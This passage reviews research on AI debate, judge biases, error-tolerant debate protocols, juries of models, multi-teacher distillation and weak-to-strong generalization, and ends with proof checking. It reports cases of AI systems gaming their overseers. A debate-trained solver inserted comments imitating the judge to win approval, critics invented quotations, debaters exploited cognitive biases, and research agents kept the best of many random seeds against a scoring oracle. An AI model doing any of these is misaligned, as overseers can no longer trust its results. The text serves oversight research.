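To see whether debate could correct an AI judge's mistaken belief, the researchers instructed the judge models to adopt the false general view. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Neither judge came close to recovering. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so the results may reflect how each model interpreted its role. Debate could affect a false belief acquired in training differently.

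Human judges were more often correct when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts after the debate were correct, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could discard the less confident verdicts, but that would leave only 27.6% of the total.

### Tactics that win votes without adding evidence

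A debater can also gain votes by changing how an argument sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the 68 debates, one side used a tactic meant to exploit a known bias: repeating an early impression, writing at greater length, using fallacious reasoning or adding professional jargon. The culprit's accuser used each tactic in some debates, and the other side used it in others.

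Together, the tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side using them, enough to raise its share of the votes from 50% to about 59%. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if the tactic swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so these figures don't represent the average rhetorical trick. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what a debater could learn through trial and error than to how debaters behave now.

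The tactics helped both honest and dishonest debaters, so they might cancel out if both sides used them equally well. They do the most damage when one side is better at them or when a tactic suits false claims better than true ones. Only about 30% of the participants who saw a manipulated debate noticed. People who correctly noticed which side was using a tactic voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

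Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference, which appears larger than the effect of any tactic, because each of the four stories had a fixed order. The two stories in which that debater spoke first may have been easier.

Letting judges do their own research may not solve the problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after searching online, even when the answers were wrong. They also argue that an earlier success in helping people supervise AI probably owed much to a simple strategy, in which people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy works well while the model is usually right, but people who use it won't catch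 the model's errors on questions they can't answer themselves.

### A protocol that expects the judge to be wrong

A developer can average out a judge's random mistakes by asking often enough, but not the systematic ones, which debaters can learn to predict. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

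One proposed protocol assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. As in the earlier protocols, the judge answers only the small questions on which Alice's argument finally rests. Bob chooses a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of the questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any other. Alice wins only if her argument still holds after Bob's replacements.

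Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark 100 of them. If Alice's claim depends on a single answer, he reverses it and wins, even if the claim is true. If she claims that most of 1,000 studies are sound, and the judge would call 700 of them sound, he can reverse 100 of those answers, but she still has 600 and wins.

A false claim can succeed only through the judge's errors, and Bob can overwrite as many answers as the judge gets wrong. He needs only to find answers whose reversal would defeat the argument. With unlimited computing power, he can always find them if the claim is false and the assumption about ε holds. He doesn't have to know where the judge's errors are, or even believe that the claim is false.

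In principle, the protocol therefore works even against a blind spot that the judge and both debaters share. Suppose all three believe that 91 is prime, and Alice says there are two primes from 90 to 97. If Bob can overwrite one of the eight answers, he can declare that 91 isn't prime and defeat the false claim. But if Alice correctly said there was one prime, Bob could defeat that claim the same way. Like the protocols for obfuscated arguments, this one rejects true claims that a few errors would overturn.

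The guarantee also depends on which questions the developer counts. Suppose people get 1% of ordinary questions wrong, all of them trick puzzles of one kind. Debaters who want to win with false claims could learn to steer towards these puzzles until they make up half of the questions that reach the judge, who would then be wrong half the time. If the developer lets Bob overwrite 1% of the questions that arise in debates, he can correct only 2% of the judge's errors.

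If the limit is instead 1% of ordinary questions, Bob can overwrite every answer about the trick puzzles. But the developer must then know how common each kind of question is in ordinary life. Bob could also freely overwrite the judge's answers to unusual questions, because these would barely count towards his limit. Alice could not rely on those answers even when they were correct, which is a serious restriction if the panel is supposed to teach something new.

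Choosing ε is also difficult because nobody can measure the judge's error rate where the truth is unknown. A developer could pay experts to spend much longer on a sample of questions and compare their answers with the judge's. The developer could also raise ε until debates stop producing useful results and then lower it slightly, though this sets ε for practicality rather than safety.

Bob's rule may also be far too long to write down. The suggested solution, borrowed from cross-examination, is to have a fresh copy of Bob, saved before the debate, decide on each question separately. The developer can test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy must work out in advance which answers Bob will need to overwrite, and it is still an open question whether debaters with limited computing power could do this.

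The protocol is least useful when the judge makes many errors. The majority vote of Kohli's nine AI judges was wrong on 28% of sentence pairs. If ε were 28%, Bob could mark 2,800 of the 10,000 questions, enough to overwrite every answer about the 1,000 studies.

### Whether a diverse jury makes fewer errors

A jury could lower ε if its members made different mistakes. Voudouris, Witte and Akata proposed this as a defence against debaters who exploit a judge's systematic errors, and Carro and colleagues later tested it.

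People judged debates more accurately in juries than alone. After a debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%, compared with 57.6% for the individual judges in the main experiment. Further discussion among the jurors did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% afterwards.

For AI juries, the researchers gave some members a true general belief and the others a false one, so that each side had the majority equally often. The outcome of discussion depended on whether the jurors were copies of one model:

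| Jury of seven | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| A mix of five models | 58.3% | 64.3% |

In the juries of copies, jurors in the minority gave up a correct answer in 16.5% of cases but a wrong one in only 8.6%. In the mixed juries, they gave up a correct answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong one in 27.8%. The mixed jurors also had different invented backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from the models alone. The researchers did not test a plain vote by mixed juries, which would have shown whether the discussion was necessary. Increasing the jury from three members to seven made no reliable difference.

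How the developer combines the verdicts matters too. *RoPoLL* proves that a single corrupted judge can shift a jury's average score by any amount. If four judges give an answer 7 points and a fifth gives it 100, the average is 25.6, but the median is still 7. The paper's more robust averaging method tolerates corruption in up to half the jury. Such methods limit the influence of outliers, but when judges share a misconception, the outlier may be the only judge who is right.

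A majority vote can therefore lower ε only to the share of questions that most jurors get wrong. This share can stay high even in a large AI jury. Kohli's nine judges, for example, were worth only about two independent votes.

### When the judge has had similar training

In a panel without human judges, the judge is another model, often from the same developer and trained on much of the same text. Its weaknesses matter more once the debaters are trained to persuade it.

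In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to convince a fixed, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that its solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that imitated the judge or an opponent. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy peaked and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising.

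In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions and earned a reward when the judge rejected them. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers instead of a judge. Accuracy also did not collapse afterwards, which matters more than the higher peak because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

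The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, until the researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words. That limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. With a judge that could not reason before answering, critics often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critic made this weaker judge more reliable. Later speeches can therefore help during training, even though they made no difference to Elasky and colleagues' labels.

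A further test measured the critic's ability to identify correct solutions separately from its ability to convince the judge. When trained with the correct answers, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

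Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues more generally that a model's verdict on an answer it is shown need not track whether the answer is correct. For a panel with a model as its judge, the result depends on who shares the mistake:

| Who believes the wrong answer | What happens in the debate |
|---|---|
| Only the proposer | The critic objects, and the judge is likely to agree |
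| The proposer and the judge | The critic objects, but the judge must check the objection against its own belief |
| The proposer and the critic | Nobody objects, so the judge must find the error alone |
| All three | Nobody objects, and the judge approves the answer |

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers rather than inventing faults, so the last two cases were how the critics usually failed. A developer can look for these cases by testing the critic and the judge on questions with known answers, but those answers have to come from outside the panel. Choosing a judge from a different model family might make the last case rarer, but the experiments don't show by how much, because every pairing used a critic and a judge from the same family.

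## Training runs with several teachers

The limits on a panel of teachers apply to the training signal it produces. They apply to the student only if the student gets all its knowledge from that signal and copies it faithfully. Most students start with knowledge of their own and copy their teachers imperfectly, so a student could end up better than every teacher even if the teachers' discussion added nothing.

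### How MAD-OPD works

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published MAD-OPD, which adds peer discussion to on-policy distillation. It uses two teachers and works in five steps:

1. The student writes an answer, such as a program, or takes one step of a longer task, such as a call to a travel-planning tool.
2. Each teacher answers the same question independently.
3. Each teacher reads both answers, revises its own and states its confidence from 0 to 100.
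4. With the whole discussion in view, each teacher goes through the student's answer and gives its probability for every token that could come next.
5. The student, which never sees the discussion, moves its own probabilities towards the teachers'.

Write p₁ and p₂ for the teachers' probabilities, π for the student's, and D for a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At each token, training lowers

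w₁D(p₁, π) + w₂D(p₂, π), where w₁ = e^(c₁/100) / (e^(c₁/100) + e^(c₂/100)).

Here c₁ and c₂ are the teachers' confidence scores, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1.

In an example from the training data, a user writes on 6 October about a trip to Japan "next month", from the 16th to the 30th. The user wants a budget plan and an insurance quote, which come from separate tools. The correct requests have November dates and a duration of 14 days. The larger teacher gave October dates and 14 days, and the smaller one gave November dates and 15 days. After each received the other's answer, both gave the correct dates and duration.

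The pair's coverage of this question was zero because neither opening answer was right, but each teacher had the part the other lacked. A vote could not have combined those parts. The student had also written October, so the larger teacher alone would have approved its mistake. After the discussion, both teachers corrected the mistake. Wang and colleagues say such complementary errors occur throughout the training data, but they don't count them.

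### What the discussion added

The main comparison used teachers with 14 and 8 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The agentic average covers three tests of using tools over many steps, and the code average covers two programming tests:

| How the 4B student trained | Agentic average | Code average |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 18.65 | 41.50 |
| 14B teacher alone | 23.26 | 44.41 |
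| Both teachers, no discussion | 24.14 | 41.97 |
| Both teachers, discussion, equal weights | 23.95 | 46.60 |
| Both teachers, discussion, confidence weights | 25.69 | 48.12 |

The full method also had the best overall average in five other combinations of teachers and student, so it beat distillation from a single teacher, at least in these tests.

On code, adding a second teacher without discussion made the student worse. Wang and colleagues explain that the teachers may prefer different correct programs. If one would use a loop and the other a recursive function, averaging their probabilities token by token can teach the student to mix the two. Discussion lets the teachers settle on one program first. It may therefore help the student partly by making the teachers agree, even if it makes them no more accurate on average, as the martingale theorem predicts. Wang and colleagues don't report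 how often the teachers were right before and after they talked.

On the agentic tests, discussion helped only when combined with the confidence weights. This is puzzling because the weights hardly differ between teachers. Scores of 95 and 90 give weights of 0.513 and 0.487, and even scores of 100 and 0 would give only 0.73 and 0.27. Asking for confidence also changes the discussion, because each teacher sees the other's score before revising its answer. This change may matter more than the weights. The agentic results also come from single runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

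The choice of divergence, D, mattered at least as much as the discussion. Replacing reverse KL with forward KL lowered the full method's code average from 48.12 to 40.66, below that of the untrained student. A third round of discussion lowered the agentic average by 8.27 points, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the longer prompts.

The experiments lack a comparison with a single teacher that writes a draft, revises it and then grades the student with both drafts in view. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from having two teachers and how much from giving a teacher more time to work on the problem. The second explanation is plausible because all the models ran in non-thinking mode, answering without first writing out long reasoning.

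### Whether the student beat its teachers

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems with hidden tests, the 4B student solved 29.83% of problems on the first attempt, while its 14B teacher solved 25.57% and its 8B teacher solved 20.93%.

Across six combinations of models and five benchmarks, this was the only one of 30 comparisons in which the student beat the better of its two teachers.

LiveCodeBench was also where the 4B student started closest to its teachers. Before training, it solved 22.73% of the problems, which was more than the 8B teacher and 2.84 percentage points below the 14B teacher. On the other four benchmarks, it started 7 to 16 points behind the 14B teacher.

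Wang and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench to choose which saved version of each code student to report. They chose from many versions of each student but had only one of each teacher, which favours the students. On MBPP+, the programming test they did not use for this choice, the 4B student scored 66.42% and its 14B teacher scored 75.13%.

Beating each teacher is also easier than beating the pair, because one teacher may solve problems that the other can't. Showing that the student exceeded the pair's coverage would require counting the problems it solved that neither teacher could solve alone. Wang and colleagues do not report this number.

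They do report the share of LiveCodeBench problems that each model solved in at least one of 16 attempts. The percentages fit a set of 175 problems, of which the 14B teacher solved 58, the 8B teacher 54 and the student 76. The student must have solved at least 18 problems that the 14B teacher missed, but the 8B teacher may have solved those too. Together, the two teachers could have solved anywhere from 58 to 112 problems, so the percentages don't show whether the student solved any that both teachers missed.

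A student that learned from the 14B teacher alone solved 63 problems in 16 attempts, five more than its teacher. So a student can exceed its teacher on this measure without any discussion.

The teachers' scores may also understate what they taught. Each teacher answered the test directly, but during training it could see four drafts when it graded the student. The student could therefore have surpassed the teachers' test scores without surpassing the training signal. Wang and colleagues write that MAD-OPD adds no capability beyond those of the teacher pool, and their results are consistent with this.

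The two teachers in each pair came from the same family, Qwen3 or Qwen3.5. The method requires the teachers and the student to divide text into the same tokens, which makes it harder to use models from different developers. The experiments therefore don't show whether a more varied panel would teach a student more.

### Random and systematic errors

A student can exceed every teacher without any teacher knowing more than before. One way is by averaging out their random errors.

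Suppose two teachers label pictures of animals as mammals or not. The careless teacher mislabels a random 30% of the pictures. The mistaken teacher labels all whales and dolphins, which appear in 10% of the pictures, as non-mammals and makes no other errors.

| | Careless teacher | Mistaken teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 70% | 90% |
| Dog pictures labelled "mammal" | 70% | 100% |
| Whale pictures labelled "mammal" | 70% | 0% |
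| Accuracy of a student that gives the most common label for each kind of animal | 100% | 90% |

The careless teacher makes three times as many mistakes but produces the better student. With 25 pictures of each kind of animal, the careless teacher's most common label is right for about 98% of kinds, and more pictures bring this closer to 100%. More pictures from the mistaken teacher only make the student more certain that whales are not mammals. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly proves that, in its framework, a student trained on biased labels does not approach the truth as the data grow.

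The careless teacher's student needs to learn a rule for each kind of animal. With enough capacity and training, it may instead memorise the flipped labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore recommends against training a strong student for too long on a weak teacher's labels.

Averaging also requires similar questions. The student can compare many pictures of whales, but it may have nothing to compare with an isolated fact, such as the date of a minor battle. If the teachers always give the same wrong date, the labels contain no evidence that the date is wrong.

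Peer discussion, like voting, removes some random errors, but a good student may not need help with those. It most needs the panel to correct systematic errors, which are the kind a shared blind spot produces.

### How imitation can act as a vote

The student in the table always gives the most common label. If it instead copied the careless teacher's probabilities exactly and sampled its answers from them, it would say "mammal" for only 70% of whale pictures and be no better than its teacher.

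Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove this more generally in *Transcendence* (2024). If several experts label the same kinds of questions equally often, a perfect imitator learns the average of their probabilities. Its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score.

The imitator can do better by choosing its most likely answers more often. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, T. The model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.2, a split of 70% to 30% becomes 98.6% to 1.4%. When T is close to zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer, which amounts to a vote among the experts.

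This can also combine different kinds of expertise. Suppose three experts answer four-option questions on three topics. Each is always right on one topic and guesses at random on the other two, so each scores 50% overall. On any question, the average probability of the right answer is

(1 + ¼ + ¼) / 3 = ½,

compared with 1/6 for each wrong answer. A student that learns these averages and always gives the most likely answer scores 100%.

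The proof assumes that experts who don't know an answer spread their guesses evenly. If two of the three experts instead believe the same wrong answer, its average probability is 2/3, and the student learns it even though the third expert is right.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training small language models on only the moves and results of human chess games between players below a certain rating. At a temperature near zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and models trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. This is probably because weaker players often play reasonably until they blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move in a position is better than most players' own choices.

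A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in the data. The other two models also stopped at about 1500, so the limit could instead come from the models, which were small and had to play without seeing the board.

Averaging out errors and combining specialists don't take a student beyond what its teachers could achieve by voting. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, 2025) call these skill denoising and skill selection, and add a third possibility, skill generalization. A student that learns p from one teacher and "p implies q" from another might then infer q, although neither teacher knew it. Training can thus create a single model with knowledge from all the teachers, which a panel of different models lacks. The student must still make the inference, and q was already within the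 group's distributed knowledge.

### When the student knows more than the signal

A student can also exceed the panel's distributed knowledge if it brings knowledge of its own. In the three-bit example, a student that already knows bit 3 can still answer questions about it after training by A and B, who don't know it.

The data processing inequality also covers this case. Let S be what the student knows before training, T the training signal and X the fact in question. The most that the trained student can know about X is

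I(X; S, T) = I(X; S) + I(X; T | S).

The ceiling on the teachers limits only the second term, which is what the signal adds to the student's knowledge. The first term can be large even when the second is zero. Training may then help by getting the student to use what it already knows.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a model for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. Their measure of success is

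performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded confident predictions. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, and no method worked well everywhere.

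Some examples were much harder than others for the weak teachers, so their mistakes were not random, and averaging is only part of the explanation. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model had already learned the relevant concepts from its original training text, so the weak labels only had to indicate which task to perform.

They also warn that this may have been easier than supervising a superhuman model would be. The original text contained many examples of people doing the tasks well. The large model may also have been poor at predicting how a small model would err, which would have made those errors hard to imitate. A future model that can predict human mistakes might learn to reproduce them.

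The same concern applies when the student comes from the same model family as the panel or learned from similar text. The student may then hold the panel's false beliefs from the start. If so, it has no correct belief for training to bring out, and the panel's labels only reinforce the mistake.

### Which errors a student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simplified student. It is a linear model that fits its teachers' labels as closely as it can, and the errors are mean squared errors. Split the teacher's error into a part I that the student can represent and a part F that it can't. Let A be the error the student would have even with correct labels. Then

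student's error = A + I,

and the student beats its teacher by F − A. It inherits I in full and filters out F.

In one of their examples, two teachers that each have an error of 5 produce students with errors of 3 and 6. These figures fit a student with A = 2. Its error is 3 if I = 1 and F = 4, and 6 if I = 4 and F = 1, so it does better than the first teacher but worse than the second. A developer who chose teachers only by accuracy could not tell the two teachers apart.

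Random flips mostly belong to F because they follow no pattern that a simple student could learn. The rule "whales are not mammals" is simple, so it belongs to I. If a false belief is easy to state, a capable student can probably learn it.

The same setting shows what weighting the teachers can achieve. Let f be the truth, h an error that all the teachers share and εⱼ the rest of teacher j's error. With weights that add up to 1, the panel's label is

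Σ wⱼ(f + h + εⱼ) = f + h + Σ wⱼεⱼ.

Good weights can shrink the last term, but h stays the same size. It disappears only if the student can't represent it.

The teachers' disagreements do not reveal h either. If the truth were f + h and the teachers did not share this error, they would give exactly the same answers as they do when the truth is f and they share it. Li and Cai construct two such cases, where a student that learns from one teacher would be worse than that teacher in one and better in the other. Without correct labels, no method can tell the cases apart, so any method for judging whether the student is better than its teacher will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

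A small number of correct labels can be enough to determine how much to trust each teacher. With m teachers, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to m − 1, however complex the student is. Going from three teachers to nine would require about four times as many. But the labels only help find the best weights for the teachers, and even those weights don't remove h.

Li and Cai's theory covers students that combine fixed features linearly, and all their experiments use synthetic data. Fine-tuning a whole language model may filter errors differently.

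### Panels as weak teachers

Experiments with real models suggest that improving the panel does not always improve the student. Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, had GPT-2 models judge whether answers to science questions were right. They combined weak teachers that had trained on different samples of the data, or used different layers of one model as separate teachers:

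| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | GPT-2 medium student | GPT-2 large student | GPT-2 XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2 small | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| 17 copies of GPT-2 small | 68.9% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| One GPT-2 medium | 69.4% | – | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| 7 copies of GPT-2 medium | 71.4% | – | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| 13 layers of GPT-2 medium | 71.9% | – | 72.1% | 73.1% |

Combining the small teachers raised their accuracy by 2.8 points, but two of the students gained only 1.9 and 1.2 points, and the largest gained nothing. Sang and colleagues suggest that the gap between teacher and student had become too wide. Another possible explanation is that combining the teachers mostly removed random errors, which the larger students could already filter out.

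The combined layers were the most accurate teacher but produced slightly worse students than the seven copies did. Li and Cai's theory allows this, but the test had only 2,000 examples, and differences this small could be chance.

In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) made their teachers complement one another by training each new teacher mainly on the tokens that earlier ones had got wrong. They then combined the teachers' probabilities. When the teachers had trained on easy questions and the student had to answer hard ones, the teachers improved by up to 6% and the student by up to 2.28%. The method needs correct answers to the easy questions to identify which mistakes the next teacher should correct, and the teachers do not discover their shared errors from one another.

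Judged debate can also supply the training signal. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate copies of itself about short stories that the judge could not read. The debaters first learned from transcripts of earlier debates by people and by GPT-4. They then practised against each other and learned, without an answer key, from how confident the judge was in each side. As they became better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not have this effect.

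This experiment trained the debater. The result is evidence that judged debate can produce better labels, but it doesn't show what another student would learn from them. As in the earlier experiments with stories, the debaters could also quote evidence that the judge lacked.

### How far a weak signal can take a student

The strongest evidence that a weak teacher need not limit its student comes from an Anthropic experiment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to find better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The student's task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred.

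Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days. Their student performed almost as well as one trained on correct labels, even though its teacher was much weaker.

Several of the agents' methods relied on the student's own knowledge. One searched the student's internal activity, without using labels, for a pattern that separated true statements from false ones. It then trained the student mostly on examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher, and recovered 93% of the gap. Another method estimated how reliable the teacher was on each example and relied more on the student's judgment where the teacher seemed unreliable. It recovered 78%.

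Such methods could lose useful information if the teachers discuss each question first, because discussion tends to remove the disagreement that shows a label is doubtful. A developer could avoid this by keeping the teachers' answers from before the discussion as well as their final ones.

The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score based on those labels. This gave them an outside check, which they sometimes exploited by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored best. So the 97% may overstate what a developer without correct labels could achieve. But the agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, so it was not merely fitted to one test.

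Wen and colleagues then trained Claude Sonnet 4 with the method that had recovered 78% of the gap, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was only half a point, which could be chance. The model's initial preferences between pairs of responses were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect the model could have judged the pairs better, because they had asked it to choose A or B without reasoning first.

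## Tests and proof checkers as sources outside the group

Wen and colleagues' agents received scores, which gave them information that neither the weak teacher nor the student had. Such help is consistent with the ceiling argument.

Outside help can fill a gap in what the group knows by adding new evidence from a search, a measurement or an experiment. It can also check answers mechanically, for example by running a program or a proof checker, which lets the group keep a right answer that it reached by trial.

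### New evidence and mechanical checks

Looking up bit 3 in the three-bit example would give A and B new evidence. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms a guess that they are the factors of 8,051, but it adds no evidence about the factors.

Some checks do both jobs, as the suitcase lock did. For example, hidden tests for a program also convey some of what their author wanted the program to do.

New evidence can correct a blind spot that a whole profession shares. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and a vote among them in 1880 would probably have favoured it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) recounts that physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. The experiments' results did not depend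 on physicists' opinions, though a theory that made the aether unnecessary took another 18 years.

### How a checker turns a rare success into a label

Suppose a panel proposes the right answer to a question once in 200 tries and cannot tell it from the wrong ones. If a developer uses a single try as the label, the label will be right 0.5% of the time. Voting over many tries is even worse if some wrong answer comes up more often than the right one.

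Now add a checker that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The developer can keep trying until an answer passes. The chance that at least one of n independent tries is right is

1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ,

which is 63% for 200 tries and 99.3% for 1,000. On average, the 1,000 tries include five right answers and 995 wrong ones, and the checker discards all the wrong ones. The student gets a correct label that the panel could produce but would never have chosen.

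This assumes that the panel has a 1 in 200 chance on every question. Suppose it instead finds the answer once in 100 tries on half the questions and never on the other half. Its average is still 1 in 200, but 1,000 tries on each question now yield a correct label for only half of them. On the other half, the checker rejects everything the panel proposes.

The checker must also be extremely reliable, because it sees so many wrong answers. The table assumes that it accepts every right answer:

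| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% |

More tries add right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so they don't improve these shares. A checker that accepts one wrong answer in 100 would be good enough for many purposes, but here wrong answers would make up two-thirds of the training set.

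### Discussion that returns to the evidence

A group can also lose evidence that it was given. Shin's bound describes this loss for agents that receive documents once and afterwards see only one another's latest messages. A companion theorem covers procedures that keep all earlier text O and add new text A in each round, written with direct access to the evidence E. The information about the evidence is then

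I(E; O, A) = I(E; O) + I(E; A | O) ≥ I(E; O).

The last term of the sum can't be negative, so the information never falls. This guarantee comes entirely from keeping the old text, and it would hold even if A were gibberish. Access to the evidence allows the information to rise.

Shin tested the idea with a procedure in which one model reasons about a claim, a second asks questions about points that seem weakly supported, and a third answers them by going back to the documents. The third model can also remove unsupported points. The theorem does not cover this because it assumes that nothing is removed.

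The experiment measured how well the documents supported the reasoning, using what Shin calls the Supported Faithfulness Score. A language model first splits the reasoning into single claims. A claim scores zero if no passage in the documents implies it. Otherwise, its score is its similarity in meaning to the closest passage that implies it, normally between 0 and 1. The overall score is the average across all claims. If two of a response's four claims have support, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, the response scores (0.8 + 0.6 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.35.

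These are the results for GPT-4o on 300 scientific claims:

| Procedure | Score | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no discussion | 0.349 | 100% |
| Questions answered from the documents | 0.343 | 98% |
| Questions answered without returning to the documents | 0.308 | 88% |
| Debate in turns | 0.213 | 61% |
| Debate decided by majority vote | 0.006 | 1.7% |

The 98% is a recovery from the damage that debate did, not a gain over having no discussion. The 1.7% is so low mainly because a vote leaves only a verdict of about 30 characters, with almost no reasoning to score. Those verdicts were right 53.6% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the single model. The low figure therefore matters much more to a developer who wants to train a student on the panel's reasoning than to one who needs only the labels.

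Shin compares the 98% with the 88% and concludes that access to the evidence during the discussion is decisive and that the debate format matters less. The other results don't fit this conclusion well. When the discussion didn't return to the documents, questioning kept 88% of the baseline and debate kept only 61%, so the format made a larger difference than access to the evidence did. Debate also still led to a drop of about 40% when document retrieval was added.

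The score is open to doubt. Shin acknowledges that it does not directly estimate the mutual information in the theorems. FActScore, a rival measure of factual precision, gave debate 0.59 and the single model 0.32. Shin explains that debaters made many true statements that the documents didn't support. We can't use the human ratings to choose between the measures, because the raters agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict. In a second experiment, with 1,000 claims based on Wikipedia, the questioning procedure used evidence that the model had generated itself, so the experiment didn't test returning to an outside source.

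All these results come from a single author working mostly with one model. They are reasonable evidence that a discussion can drift away from its documents and that rereading the documents limits the drift, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### A proof that no teacher could have supplied

Mathematics has the most reliable mechanical checks. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. The kernel follows fixed rules, so it doesn't share the misconceptions of the model that wrote the proof. It could contain a bug, but according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

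On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square table. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are efficient shortcuts for calculating the determinants of large tables, and the conjecture was that there are none for permanents.

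Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the proof shows any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for an n × n table, where c is a positive constant. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of n. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day.

An internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's proof. The company's documentation, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, stated that no human mathematician had checked it. Lean, a proof checker, certified it. Experts voting on the conjecture beforehand might well have guessed that it was true, but none could have given a student the proof.

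Lean provided a way to recognise the proof once a model had found it, but no new facts about permanents. The proof follows from axioms that mathematicians already accepted, so in the ceiling argument's broad sense, a group could always have worked it out.

A proof checker can verify a proof that nobody understands. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another major problem in complexity theory. The proof had a Lean certificate even though apparently no human had understood it yet.

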